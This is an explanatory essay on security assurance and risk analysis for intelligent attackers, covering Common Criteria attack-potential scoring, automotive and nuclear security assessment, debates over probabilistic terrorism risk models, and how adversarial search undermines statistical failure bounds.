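An attack that takes several experts more than six months scores at least 27. One that a layman can carry out within a week, with public information and unlimited access, scores 1 plus any points for equipment. The points rank attacks by effort, so a score of 20 doesn't mean an attack is half as likely as one that scores 10.

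For smartcards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it, because repeating it may be trivial once somebody publishes a script. By GlobalPlatform's figures, an attack that takes several experts over four months to find earns 13 points for time and expertise. If a layman can repeat it within a day, the repetition adds 3 points. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), evaluators add the two scores because both phases make up the complete attack. The total therefore describes the effort of the first attacker better than that of later attackers who only repeat the attack.

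Under *CEM:2022*, the Common Criteria evaluation manual, evaluators check a product's ordinary functions by testing some of its interfaces and repeating a sample of the developer's tests, which they may pick at random. But they search for vulnerabilities deliberately. They may send malformed commands, fill the audit log or interrupt a security process halfway, and for more demanding evaluations they look for known attacks in conference papers and university theses. If protection depends on a password that users choose, they assume the worst case.

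Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators are not expected to test potential vulnerabilities that would take a stronger attacker than the one assumed. The certificate is therefore an effort-bounded claim that attackers up to a stated strength did not, or would not, succeed. It also goes out of date. The same guidance recommends a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more pass between the last search and the final report.

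Physical locks show how such a claim can expire. *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in the third edition of Anderson's textbook, describes insurance laboratories that spend a fixed amount of effort looking for flaws. In 2000, such a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes, but ignored bumping, in which a burglar jolts the lock open with a specially cut key. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat, although the certified locks themselves had not changed.

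Carmakers use frequency and effort ratings on the same vehicle. LDRA's *ISO/SAE 21434 software certification for automotive cybersecurity* describes how engineers rate each hazardous event under ISO 26262, the safety standard for faults in a car's electronics. They rate its severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and controllability is whether the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how much care the developers must take. At the most demanding level, the standard also gives a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours.

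ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on the same electronics, and one of its purposes is to keep up with evolving attack methods (ISO/SAE, 2021). Engineers take the safety part of the impact rating from ISO 26262, so they judge an injury on the same scale whatever caused it (*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, 2023). Instead of using exposure and failure rates, they rate the feasibility of each attack path, which is high when the attack takes little effort. The standard does not require a particular rating method, but it recommends three, including the Common Criteria approach and part of a widely used scoring system for software vulnerabilities (Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting, 2025).

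Suppose a fault can switch off a car's headlights. This does little harm in daylight, so when engineers assess the risk of an accidental fault, they can account for how much time the car spends on dark roads. An attacker who can send the switch-off command will wait for a dark road, preferably one with a bend, and may combine the attack with a second fault that makes the car harder to control. The rarity of the dangerous situation therefore lowers the risk from accidents but gives little protection against him. Engineers rate the attack as highly feasible if the command is easy to send, regardless of how many such attackers there are, and even if nobody has yet wanted to send it.

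### The design basis threat at a nuclear plant

Nuclear engineers have to protect reactors against both accidents and intruders. For accidents they use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which multiplies the frequency of an initial event by the probability of each failure that follows. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its emergency generators fail in one of every 1,000 such outages, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in one of every ten of those cases. This sequence would damage the core about once in 200,000 years. Analysts can estimate the frequency of the initial event from records of component failures or, for earthquakes and storms, from regional history.

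Protecting a plant against intruders starts with a design basis threat, the adversary that the authorities specify and the plant must be able to defeat. *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Huning and Harrison, 2021), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises governments to write one. Officials screen the known threats for motivation, intention or capability, use those that remain to describe a representative adversary, and then adjust the description for policy reasons. American authorities classify or restrict their versions.

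Engineers then calculate how well the plant would resist that adversary:

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

Here $P_I$, the probability of interruption, is the chance that the guards detect the attack early enough to arrive before it succeeds. $P_N$, the probability of neutralization, is the chance that they defeat the intruders once they arrive. The product of the two, $P_E$, is the effectiveness of the protection system.

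To find $P_I$, analysts draw up a timeline for each credible route into the plant. Say the guards need four minutes to reach a pump room. Intruders who cut through the fence still need six minutes to finish their attack, and those who reach the building wall need five, so an alarm at either point comes in time. If the fence sensor detects them with probability 0.8 and the wall sensor with probability 0.5, independently, then $P_I$ is $1 - 0.2\times0.5$, or 0.9. A camera inside the pump room adds nothing to $P_I$, because guards responding to it would arrive too late. With a $P_N$ of 0.9, the protection is 81% effective on this route.

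Suppose two other routes are equally well protected, but a drainage tunnel has a single sensor that gives timely warning only 30% of the time. Effectiveness there is $0.3\times0.9$, or 27%. Intruders who chose among the four routes at random would fail 67.5% of the time, but intruders who had studied the plant would take the tunnel and fail only 27% of the time. More sensors on the three good routes would raise the average without improving protection in the tunnel. For a capable adversary, the relevant $P_E$ is therefore the lowest of any route.

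All of these probabilities are conditional on an attack. They come partly from simulated battles between guards and intruders, and the IAEA cautions against relying on simulations alone because they may miss practical problems in the response.

Huning and Harrison thought a complete security PRA was unlikely, partly because they doubted that anyone could estimate the missing attack frequency with acceptable uncertainty. Attacks don't start with random component failures, and too few have occurred to establish a reasonable distribution. Huning and Harrison also note that people learn in ways that nature doesn't and are generally intelligent enough not to repeat an attack. They had these doubts even though they expected a complete PRA to bring real benefits. They were writing for the US Department of Energy, which was exploring ways to use PRA in security. Security costs had grown since the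 attacks of September 2001, and a PRA might show where a plant could safely spend less.

The second reason is that attackers and defenders learn from past attacks, which would be a problem even if the records were longer. Records of a thousand earthquakes help to predict the next one because studying earthquakes doesn't change how the rock behaves. After a thousand attacks, though, defenders would know more about what to fix and attackers about what to avoid, so the next attack might resemble none of them.

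Security analysts would also struggle to estimate how plant operators would perform during an attack and how much radioactive material explosives might release. But Huning and Harrison think analysts could borrow other tools from PRA. For example, analysts could work backwards from a release of radioactive material to the acts that might cause it, instead of starting from a fixed list of attacks. That would help them find the tunnel without estimating how often anyone would use it.

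The security engineers' objection to probabilities is therefore quite narrow. If attacks on the plant occur $f$ times a year, the number that succeed each year is

$$f\,(1-P_E)$$

Security engineers estimate $P_E$, just as cryptographers calculate the chance of guessing a key. But security engineers rarely estimate $f$, or how often an intelligent attacker will find a gap they have missed. The factors $P_E$ and $f$ also aren't independent, since strong protection may deter attackers or send them to easier targets. Terrorism risk models try to estimate attack probabilities, but operators can defend a plant against a design basis threat without such an estimate.

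### How much defence is enough?

Huning and Harrison point out that designers who don't know the frequency of attacks can't easily weigh security measures against ordinary safety measures, such as a guard tower against another backup pump. Anderson has a similar difficulty. His rough measure of assurance is whether capable, motivated people have attacked the system enough, and he immediately asks how to define "enough".

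Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a claim that some measure is necessary for security can't be refuted. Suppose an expert says that a password must have at least eight characters to be secure. Refuting this would require finding a shorter password that is secure, meaning that nobody will ever guess it, and no observation can establish that. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but the expert can always answer that the attack hasn't happened yet.

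The same reasoning applies to any claim that a defence is necessary. A successful attack can show that the defenders need another measure, but no observation can show that they can do without an existing one, so measures accumulate. By contrast, a safety engineer with a target for residual risk can at least stop adding measures when the estimated risk falls below the target.

A weaker claim, that a measure improves security, is also hard to refute. If people who use the measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't, its supporters can say that it is a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, or that attackers currently have an easier way in. The attack may also be too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If it affects one user in a million each year, a useful comparison would need millions of users over several years.

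Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Following it is enough to stop a breach at one company from exposing an account at another, but if it were necessary, people would have to do something impossible. A person with 100 random 40-bit passwords would have to remember 4,000 bits, plus about 525 more to match passwords to accounts, which is equivalent to memorizing 1,362 digits of pi. Experts who recommend dozens of such measures have no evidence for ranking them, so users have no good way to decide which to skip, and most ignore the list.

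This is a strong objection to the way people give security advice, but it has less force against the claims that replace coverage claims. Herley himself says that a successful attack can falsify a claim that a defence is *sufficient*. A cryptographer who states a bound on forgery makes a claim of this kind, as does a laboratory that certifies a card against attackers of a stated strength. Neither has to say that no cheaper design would do. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) goes further, suggesting that security claims must evolve through counterexamples, as Popper thought scientific theories should. Lowe's attack on the seventeen-year-old protocol is an example, since it refuted a claim about the protocol and led to a better protocol.

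Defenders can sometimes test whether a measure is worth keeping. Herley accepts that a claim of improvement becomes falsifiable if its supporters state the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. A nuclear plant can create those conditions in an exercise instead of waiting for a real attack. If, over enough trials, mock intruders fail equally often whether a new row of sensors is on or off, the operator has evidence that the sensors add little against that kind of attack. Other intruders might try something the exercise left out, so the result supports removing the sensors only if the exercise covered the attacks the operator bought them for.

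Security engineering does have some stopping rules. Evaluators can stop at the assumed attack potential, and a nuclear operator can stop once the plant reliably defeats the design basis threat. But someone has to choose that level of threat, and a decade without attacks won't show that it was too high. Herley notes that critics of risk analysis complain about missing probabilities for attacks, yet people who do without those probabilities still make subjective judgements of plausibility. He thinks probabilistic methods can be very useful in practice if they assume realistic attackers, who don't know everything and can't change their methods without some effort or expense.

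## Attempts to assign probabilities to intelligent attackers

Some risk analysts think security engineers give up too easily on estimating attack frequencies. They argue that an analyst can use a probability to express her uncertainty about which target a terrorist group will choose, just as she can for when a pump will fail. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) applied this view in its first national assessment of bioterrorism risk, completed in 2006.

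DHS adapted PRA from nuclear safety. Its event tree divided an attack into 18 stages, starting with how often a terrorist group would begin one, and gave each outcome at a stage a probability that could depend on earlier outcomes. Separate models estimated how many people each course of events would kill. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$\text{Risk} = P(A)\times P(S\mid A)\times C$$

Here $P(A)$ is the probability of an attack, $P(S\mid A)$ is the probability that it succeeds if someone attempts it, and $C$ is the harm from a successful attack. Engineers who defend a nuclear plant against a design basis threat estimate $P(S\mid A)$ and don't need $P(A)$. DHS wanted all three so that it could rank agents such as anthrax and smallpox.

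DHS asked the National Research Council to review the assessment. The committee's main objection in *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) was that the tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events whose probabilities did not depend on how much damage each choice would do.

Treating attack probabilities as fixed can overstate the value of a defense. Suppose experts think a group has a 70% chance of using agent X and a 30% chance of using agent Y, and an attack would kill 10,000 people with X or 9,000 with Y. A vaccine would cut the deaths from X to 1,000. If the attack probabilities stay fixed, buying the vaccine reduces expected deaths per attack from 9,700 to 3,400. But a group that wants to kill as many people as possible, and can see the vaccine stockpile, will switch to Y and kill 9,000.

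The committee thought the rankings were probably biased by an amount that nobody could assess, and recommended that DHS not base decisions on them until it had corrected the faults. Some of its members also criticized the assessment as unnecessarily complex in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008).

### Probabilities as statements of belief

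In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended attack probabilities against the objection that intelligence about terrorists is too incomplete to support a number. They reply that governments already act on such intelligence, but express it in words that people misread. In 1951, American analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When State Department staff asked what odds they meant, Sherman Kent of the Board of National Estimates said 65 to 35 in favour, much higher than the staff had understood. He then asked his co-authors on the estimate, whose odds ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against, a disagreement that numbers would at least have exposed.

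The other objection is that terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues suggest that analysts estimate attack probabilities for the defences in place now and re-estimate them when the defences change. They assume that "all probabilities are conditional on our current state of knowledge", and see no fundamental difference in this respect between a terrorist and a natural hazard. In the vaccine example, experts who considered the stockpile might raise the probability of Y to 90%. Expected deaths would then be 8,200, close to the right answer.

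Revising the estimates works if the experts know what the group has noticed. Ezell and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to tell whether an adversary knows about a defence and has changed plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing decision makers both the original and revised estimates. They also think experts can compare the likelihood of two attacks more easily than they can give an absolute probability for either, so a ranking may be more realistic than a frequency.

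### When the attacker uses the ranking

Brown and Cox (2011), two members of the review committee, replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that even a ranking can be self-defeating. They imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking picks the third, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero.

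A different attacker has no idea which attack will work, so he trusts the defender's experts and tries whichever one they rank as most likely to succeed. This makes the ranking self-fulfilling, and the experts could have produced an equally accurate one at random. Even if the experts did identical work in both cases, their accuracy would depend on the attacker's decision rule, which doesn't appear in the risk formula.

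The second factor in the formula has a similar problem. Suppose a gate is broken on one day in a hundred. An intruder who comes on a random day has a 1% chance of finding it open, but one who watches the gate and waits has a chance close to 100%. Brown and Cox call this difference the attacker's patience. An analyst who doesn't know how patient the attacker is can't say how likely an attack is to succeed "given that it occurs".

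DHS could avoid the self-defeating and self-fulfilling rankings by keeping its results secret, but Brown and Cox's main example applies even if the attacker never sees the analysis.

### An attacker who does research first

An attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks, perhaps on two port cities. Both sides initially believe that attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6. A successful attack on an undefended city kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts deaths in either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds, so the defences don't affect his choice.

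B looks like the attacker's better option. A conventional analysis therefore gives B an attack probability of 1 and recommends spending the whole budget on defending against it. That is the right decision if the attacker knows no more than the defender.

But suppose he can find out whether B will work before he commits himself, and can't do the same for A. With probability 0.6 he learns that B will work, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. Defending only against B then saves an expected

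$$0.6\times 900{,}000 = 540{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

Splitting the defence saves

$$0.6\times 800{,}000 + 0.4\times 0.3\times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000 \text{ lives}$$

The conventional plan has an expected death toll of 36,000 because it leaves A undefended, and the attacker chooses A in 40% of cases. His research also makes the multiplication in the risk formula invalid. He chooses B with probability 0.6, and B then always succeeds. An analyst who multiplied that 0.6 by the original success probability, also 0.6, would put the chance of a successful B attack at 36% instead of 60%.

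The attacker's research matters only if it could change his choice. If it can only show that B's chances are 0.4 or 0.8 and A's are 0.25 or 0.35, he will choose B whatever he finds, so the defender should concentrate on B.

The defender in this example can still assign probabilities to the attacker. She can calculate the 0.4 and 0.6 without knowing what he found, as long as she knows that he is able to research B. If she is unsure of that, she can give it a probability too, and splitting the defence is better if that probability is above 62.5%. Ezell and colleagues' principle therefore still holds, but an event tree that leaves out the attacker's research leads to the wrong recommendation.

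Brown and Cox's remedy is for a defender who has no good basis for choosing that probability. She lists the attack probabilities that are consistent with what she knows, which they call an uncertainty set, and picks the defence whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest. This is a form of robust optimization. On their assumptions, the expected deaths are:

| Defence | No useful research | Research on B | Research on both |
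|---|---|---|---|
| A heavily | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| B heavily | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Both lightly | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

In the last column, the attacker chooses A if he finds that both attacks would work. The worst result for the split defence is 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending only B, so the defender splits. But if the attacker turns out to have no useful research, splitting leads to 60,000 more deaths than defending only B.

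The numbers also don't support Brown and Cox's claim that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both options. They argue that there is then a 28% chance that he finds neither will work and stays at home, but the attacks he calls off would have failed anyway. He succeeds 72% of the time, compared with 60% when he can't do any research.

### Records that point the wrong way

Brown and Cox also construct a case in which a defender has plenty of data and still chooses the wrong defence to strengthen. Attackers have tried type A attacks 1,100 times, succeeding in 46% of them, and type B attacks 1,011 times, succeeding in 11%. A defender who can strengthen only one defence would naturally choose the one against A.

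The attackers know that some of them are much better trained than others. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% of type A and 10% of type B. Type B attacks are therefore easier for both groups, and type A looks easier in the combined record only because the elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens its defenses against type A and drives everyone to type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

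Ezell and a co-author responded that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have. They also cite an evaluation of a crisis-forecasting system built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which naive models that relied largely on earlier events came close to the system's targets of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. But a model that only assumes current conditions will continue misses the start and end of every conflict, which are the events a government most needs to predict.

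### Replacing probabilities with choices

The National Academies committee suggested several ways to repair the DHS assessment. In one, analysts turn the event tree into a decision tree and assume that the terrorist, at each of his decisions, takes the branch with the greatest expected damage. They still assign probabilities to chance events and to the defender's actions, because the terrorist can't be sure of them. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) likewise bases a model for managing bioterrorism risk on adversaries who can observe the country's vulnerabilities.

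Another version has three moves. The government chooses a set of defences $d$. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack $a$ that will do the most damage. The government then limits the damage with a response $m$, using whatever it has already bought. The best initial choice solves

$$\min_d\ \max_a\ \min_m\ \left(\text{damage}_{d,a}-\text{mitigation}_{d,a,m}\right)$$

Suppose the government could buy, for the price of the vaccine, a treatment that cuts deaths from either of the invented agents, X or Y, to 5,000. With the experts' fixed probabilities, the vaccine looks better, at 3,400 expected deaths. If the attacker can choose the agent, the vaccine leaves 9,000 deaths and the treatment leaves 5,000.

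The National Academies published this model in an appendix that describes it as prescriptive rather than descriptive. It is meant to recommend defences, and it represents terrorists realistically to that end. The committee considered it very conservative. If a group has a goal other than killing as many people as possible, the defender should do no worse than the model indicates, as long as the damage estimates are right and the list of attacks is complete.

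This approach does not estimate how often attacks occur. The committee recommended deleting the attack-frequency stage of the DHS tree, which leaves a risk *per attack*. A government can use that figure to choose between a vaccine and a treatment, but not to weigh either against road safety, because that comparison depends on how often attacks occur.

Ezell and colleagues object that these models also leave out intelligence about attackers. If an agency knows that a group has spent two years trying to buy one particular agent, it will want to use that fact, even if another agent would kill more people.

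### A distribution over possible attackers

Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, offer a way to use such information. They assume that the attacker does whatever best serves his goals, but that the defender is unsure what those goals are and what the attacker believes. Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's goals and beliefs, or at least share a known distribution over them. Rios and Rios Insua find this unrealistic for terrorists, who try to hide their goals and beliefs.

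One method turns uncertainty about the attacker into a probability for each attack. The analyst assigns probability distributions to the attacker's possible goals and beliefs, draws one set of goals and beliefs at random, and works out which attack an attacker with that set would choose. After thousands of draws, the share of simulated attackers who choose an attack is its estimated probability.

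In their example, the defender decides whether to put undercover marshals on aircraft, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing her choice. One simulated terrorist might value a successful hijacking at 90, a failed one at 0 and staying at home at 15. He thinks there is a 60% chance of marshals, and that he would succeed with probability 0.2 if they are there and 0.8 if they aren't. His overall chance of success is

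$$0.6\times0.2+0.4\times0.8=0.44$$

The attempt is worth $0.44\times90$, or about 40, to him. He values staying at home at 15, so he goes ahead. Another draw might produce a terrorist who values staying at home at 45 and so would not make the attempt.

The hijacker's 60% depends on how he thinks the defender reasons, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain as far as the defender's information allows. Beyond that point, they use a noninformative distribution, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They then check whether the recommendation depends on the choice of distribution. If it does, the defender needs more intelligence before she relies on the answer.

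The example has two classes of terrorist. In 10,000 draws from each class, the terrorist attempted a hijacking in 84% of draws from the first and 39% from the second. The defender thinks 80% of the threat comes from the first class, so she puts the probability of an attempt at about 75%. On her own scale of values, the expected utility is then 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

If $p$ is the probability of an attempt, the example's figures give a utility of $80-8p$ with marshals and $100-72p$ without them. Marshals are better whenever $p$ is above about 31%, so the 75% estimate could be more than twice the true probability without changing the decision. The estimate deserves much less trust as a forecast of how often people will try to hijack aircraft, because it depends on the ranges someone chose for terrorists' values and beliefs.

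Rios and Rios Insua acknowledge that real problems may have hundreds of possible decisions and that the full calculation can become intractable. They defend the assumption of a rational attacker by citing research that terrorists tend to use limited resources where they can do significant damage with a high chance of success.

### Measuring effort instead of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), to separate the strength of a system from the behaviour of its attackers. They started from the measures that reliability engineers use, such as the average time to failure. They matched a failure with a security breach, a fault with a vulnerability, and the system's conditions of use with its population of attackers, but time was the hardest part to translate.

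A computer that nobody attacks can run for twenty years without a breach, so a clean record is little evidence of its strength. An attacker may spend months studying another copy of the system, and the target's operating time doesn't include that effort. Someone who plants a hidden weakness during development does the work before the system exists. A bribe takes effect almost instantly, and its chance of success depends on its size.

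Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed replacing time with effort, which would combine money, hours, skill and experience. Engineers could then speak of the mean effort to the next breach, or the probability that a system resists an attack involving a given amount of effort. Unlike the points in a Common Criteria rating, these would be probabilities, and observed breaches could confirm or refute them.

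Suppose each hour of skilled attack is equally likely to produce a breach, and the mean effort to breach is 500 hours. The probability that the system survives $e$ hours of attack is then $\exp(-e/500)$, which is 82% for 100 hours and 2% for 2,000 hours. An owner who wants to know the risk per year must also estimate how much effort attackers will spend. If they spend 100 hours a year in nine years out of ten and 2,000 hours in the tenth, the chance of getting through a year without a breach is about 74%.

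Littlewood and colleagues focused on the first part, breaches per unit of effort, because the second part varies between settings and is hard to determine. Their approach therefore does not give an attack frequency.

They called the proposal tentative and advised researchers to begin with systems that need only modest security, since these would produce enough breaches to study. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed up with two experiments on how to measure attackers' effort and reward. LAAS, a French research laboratory, later built tools that search a Unix system for vulnerabilities, map the paths from an attacker to a target, and calculate the mean effort to reach it. The tools also calculate the effort along the shortest path, which is a better estimate for an attacker who already knows that path.

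The illustration is weak because it assumes a constant hourly rate. Attackers learn as they go, so the 400th hour may be more productive than the first. A published script can also sharply reduce, overnight, the mean effort an attack requires, as it can for smartcards.

### Attackers more capable than the analyst

All of these methods need a list of possible attacks, or at least some experience of how attackers search for them. For ordinary criminals and known terrorist groups, analysts can draw on past cases, captured documents and exercises in which people play the attacker. If the attacker is better than the analyst at finding weaknesses, each of these sources may leave out the attack he would choose. An analyst who could reliably work out his best attack would be as capable as he is, just as a chess player who could predict all of a grandmaster's moves could play like one.

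Adding a third option to Brown and Cox's example shows the effect of the omission. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the attacker finds an attack C that always succeeds, kills a million people and is unaffected by either defence. Otherwise he researches B as before. Expected deaths rise from 144,000 to about 315,000 under the split defence, and from 180,000 to 344,000 under the defence of B. Splitting is still better, so the analysis of the original two attacks identified the better defence. But it underestimated the residual risk under that defence by more than a factor of two, and the defender could not have detected the error from the analysis itself.

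A wider uncertainty set helps only if someone has thought of C. A noninformative distribution has the same limitation, because it spreads probability evenly over the listed options and gives none to anything else. An effort measure can include unlisted attacks if the attackers in the experiments found some of them, but the 500 hours is then an estimate for people with those attackers' skills. The experiment provides no evidence about a much more capable attacker, who might need five hours.

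A defender can also be wrong about what such an attacker believes. In another example from Rios and Rios Insua, she has divided her resources equally between two sites, and each site's probability of stopping an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker doesn't know the division, and she thinks he overestimates the first site's share. Under their method, she should move 15% of the total from the first site to the second, which he will then attack with an estimated probability of 94%. On those figures, his chance of success falls from 50% to about 37%.

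If the attacker has secretly learned the true division, he will attack the first site, where only 35% of the resources remain, and succeed with probability 65%. Had the defender left the resources equal, he would have succeeded half the time at either site, whatever he knew. The recommended move is better than an equal division if her model of his beliefs is right, and she would need to be at least 54% sure that it is to justify the move.

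## What deliberate search does to a failure estimate

IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, lists the assumptions behind the usual failure bound for equipment that acts only in an emergency, such as the system that shuts down a reactor. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) discusses these assumptions for a nuclear plant. Besides the matching distributions and independent runs that the rule of three needs, the standard requires that the testers can recognize a failure and that the system passes every one of more than 100 tests.

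Nuclear engineers can meet most of these conditions. The system resets after each shutdown, so every run starts from the same state, and the correct response to a simulated emergency is to shut the reactor down. Assessors of Britain's Sizewell B plant ran 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. A system that failed once in a thousand emergencies on average would have had less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

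An attacker who arrives after the tests makes the distribution of inputs in use differ from the distribution in the tests. The test evidence itself does not change, and the runs are still as independent as they were. Assessors can even relax the independence assumption. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a conservative theorem for checking how much confidence remains when independence is in doubt.

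### From an average to a maximum

The failure rate in natural use is still the average $\theta = \sum_i \theta_i w_i$, but let each $i$ now stand for a concrete scenario, with failure probability $\theta_i$ and natural frequency $w_i$. An adversary replaces the frequencies $w_i$ with frequencies $a_i$ of his own choosing. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst he can do is

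$$\max_a \sum_i \theta_i a_i = \max_i \theta_i$$

and he achieves it by giving all the weight to the scenario where the system is most likely to fail.

The natural frequencies no longer appear on the right-hand side, so a small $\theta$ barely limits the maximum. Any scenario that makes up less than a thousandth of ordinary use can fail every time without violating a bound of one in a thousand on $\theta$. If the system always responds to the same concrete scenario in the same way, each $\theta_i$ is either 0 or 1, and the worst-case failure rate is 1 if any failing scenario exists, however rare.

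The maximum can also mislead. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) gives the example of the simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems such as scheduling deliveries. For every common version, mathematicians have constructed problems that take exponentially long to solve, but in practice the method always runs quickly. Constructing one of these problems was hard enough to justify a research paper. Someone who judged the method by its worst case would reject it for no practical benefit, unless an opponent could choose the problems.

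### One failure in a million

Suppose a system faces a million equally likely scenarios and fails in exactly one of them. Testers who draw 3,000 at random have a 99.7% chance of seeing no failures, in which case they conclude, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. In natural use this is true, and very cautious, because the actual rate is one in a million.

Now someone starts looking for the failure. If he tries scenarios at random, he misses it $n$ times in a row with probability $(1-10^{-6})^n$. Setting this to one half gives

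$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{10^{-6}} \approx 693{,}000$$

(If the adversary keeps a list and never repeats a scenario, he needs 500,000 tries.) Whether that protects the system depends on how long each try takes. At one try per second, on a simulator or a copy of the software, he needs eight days. At ten minutes per try, on a test track, he needs 13 years.

But most systems reveal more than pass or fail. A car that stops 20 centimetres from an obstacle came closer to failing than one that stops two metres away. In the best case for the attacker, he can use each response to rule out half of the remaining scenarios. After 20 tries he has narrowed $2^{20}$ scenarios, slightly over a million, to one. On the test track that takes about three and a half hours.

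Feedback also changes how the attacker's work grows with the number of scenarios. With a billion scenarios instead of a million, blind search would take a thousand times as long, while a search that uses feedback to halve the remaining scenarios with each try would take ten more tries.

Real feedback rarely halves the possibilities with each guess, but weaker feedback can still shorten a search greatly. A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief can set the dials one at a time and open the lock in at most 60 tries. A failure may also give no warning, and then the attacker has to search blindly. Designers of cryptographic keys aim for this, because an attacker could find a 128-bit key in 128 tries if each wrong guess halved the possibilities.

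Fuzzers look for faults by feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs. A greybox fuzzer uses feedback to guide the search. It monitors which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach something new and alters those further. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that this makes the probability of finding a particular error increase during the search, an effect it calls adaptive bias. Good-Turing and similar estimates treat that probability as constant, so an early estimate can understate how easily the fuzzer will find the error later.

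Böhme and colleagues proposed corrected estimators, but Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues still describe adaptive bias as an obstacle to estimating how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, 2026). They examine a proposed rule that the bias is smallest when the number of program parts the fuzzer has reached exactly once equals the number it has reached exactly twice.

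The attacker also has to search only once. After finding the failing scenario, he can repeat it as often as he can stage it, against every copy of the same software, until somebody fixes the fault. The time to a fix varies a great deal. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson describes the phones and laptops of around 2010 as "sort-of secure" because they received patches once a month. A fault in a car of that period required a physical recall.

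### An adversary with limited influence

Most adversaries fall between the weather, which ignores the system's faults, and someone who can produce any scenario at will. Suppose an adversary can raise the frequency of scenarios, but none by more than a factor $k$. Then $a_i \le k\,w_i$ for every scenario, and

$$\sum_i \theta_i a_i \;\le\; \sum_i \theta_i\, k\, w_i \;=\; k\,\theta$$

so the risk is at most $k$ times the natural rate. In the million-scenario example, an adversary with a factor of 1,000 can make the system fail once in a thousand scenarios. He needs a factor of a million to make it fail every time.

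The testers don't know the true failure rate, though, only that it is probably below one in a thousand. If an adversary's search raises the rate by a factor of ten, they can claim only that it is probably below one in a hundred. If the factor is 1,000, they can claim nothing. To keep the original claim against a factor of $k$, they need $k$ times as many tests.

Bishop and Povyakalo derive the same factor for test results divided into types. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five types of emergency in proportion to how often each is expected to occur. The rarest type is expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies, so it gets six tests. If the proportions are right, the 95% bound is one failure in a thousand. If the rarest type actually makes up 10.2% of emergencies, it is 51 times as frequent as expected but has still been tested only six times. The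 bound rises by the same factor, to about 5% (an exact calculation gives 4%).

More tests can fix this. With 300 extra tests of the rarest type, the worst case is only 2.3 times the original bound. With 300 extra tests of every type, the original bound holds whichever type gains the ten percentage points.

If an attacker can choose the type, the same formula shows that the testers need about 3,000 tests of each type, or 15,000 altogether. That is feasible, but it covers only an attacker who chooses the type and leaves the details to chance. If he also sets the temperature, the pressure and the timing, every combination is a separate type, and a million types require about three billion tests.

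Engineers who know the new distribution need fewer new tests, because they can re-weight the results they already have, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes. This works for a move to a rainier country, because the new frequencies can be written down in advance. It doesn't work for an adversary, whose frequencies depend on which tests the system would fail.

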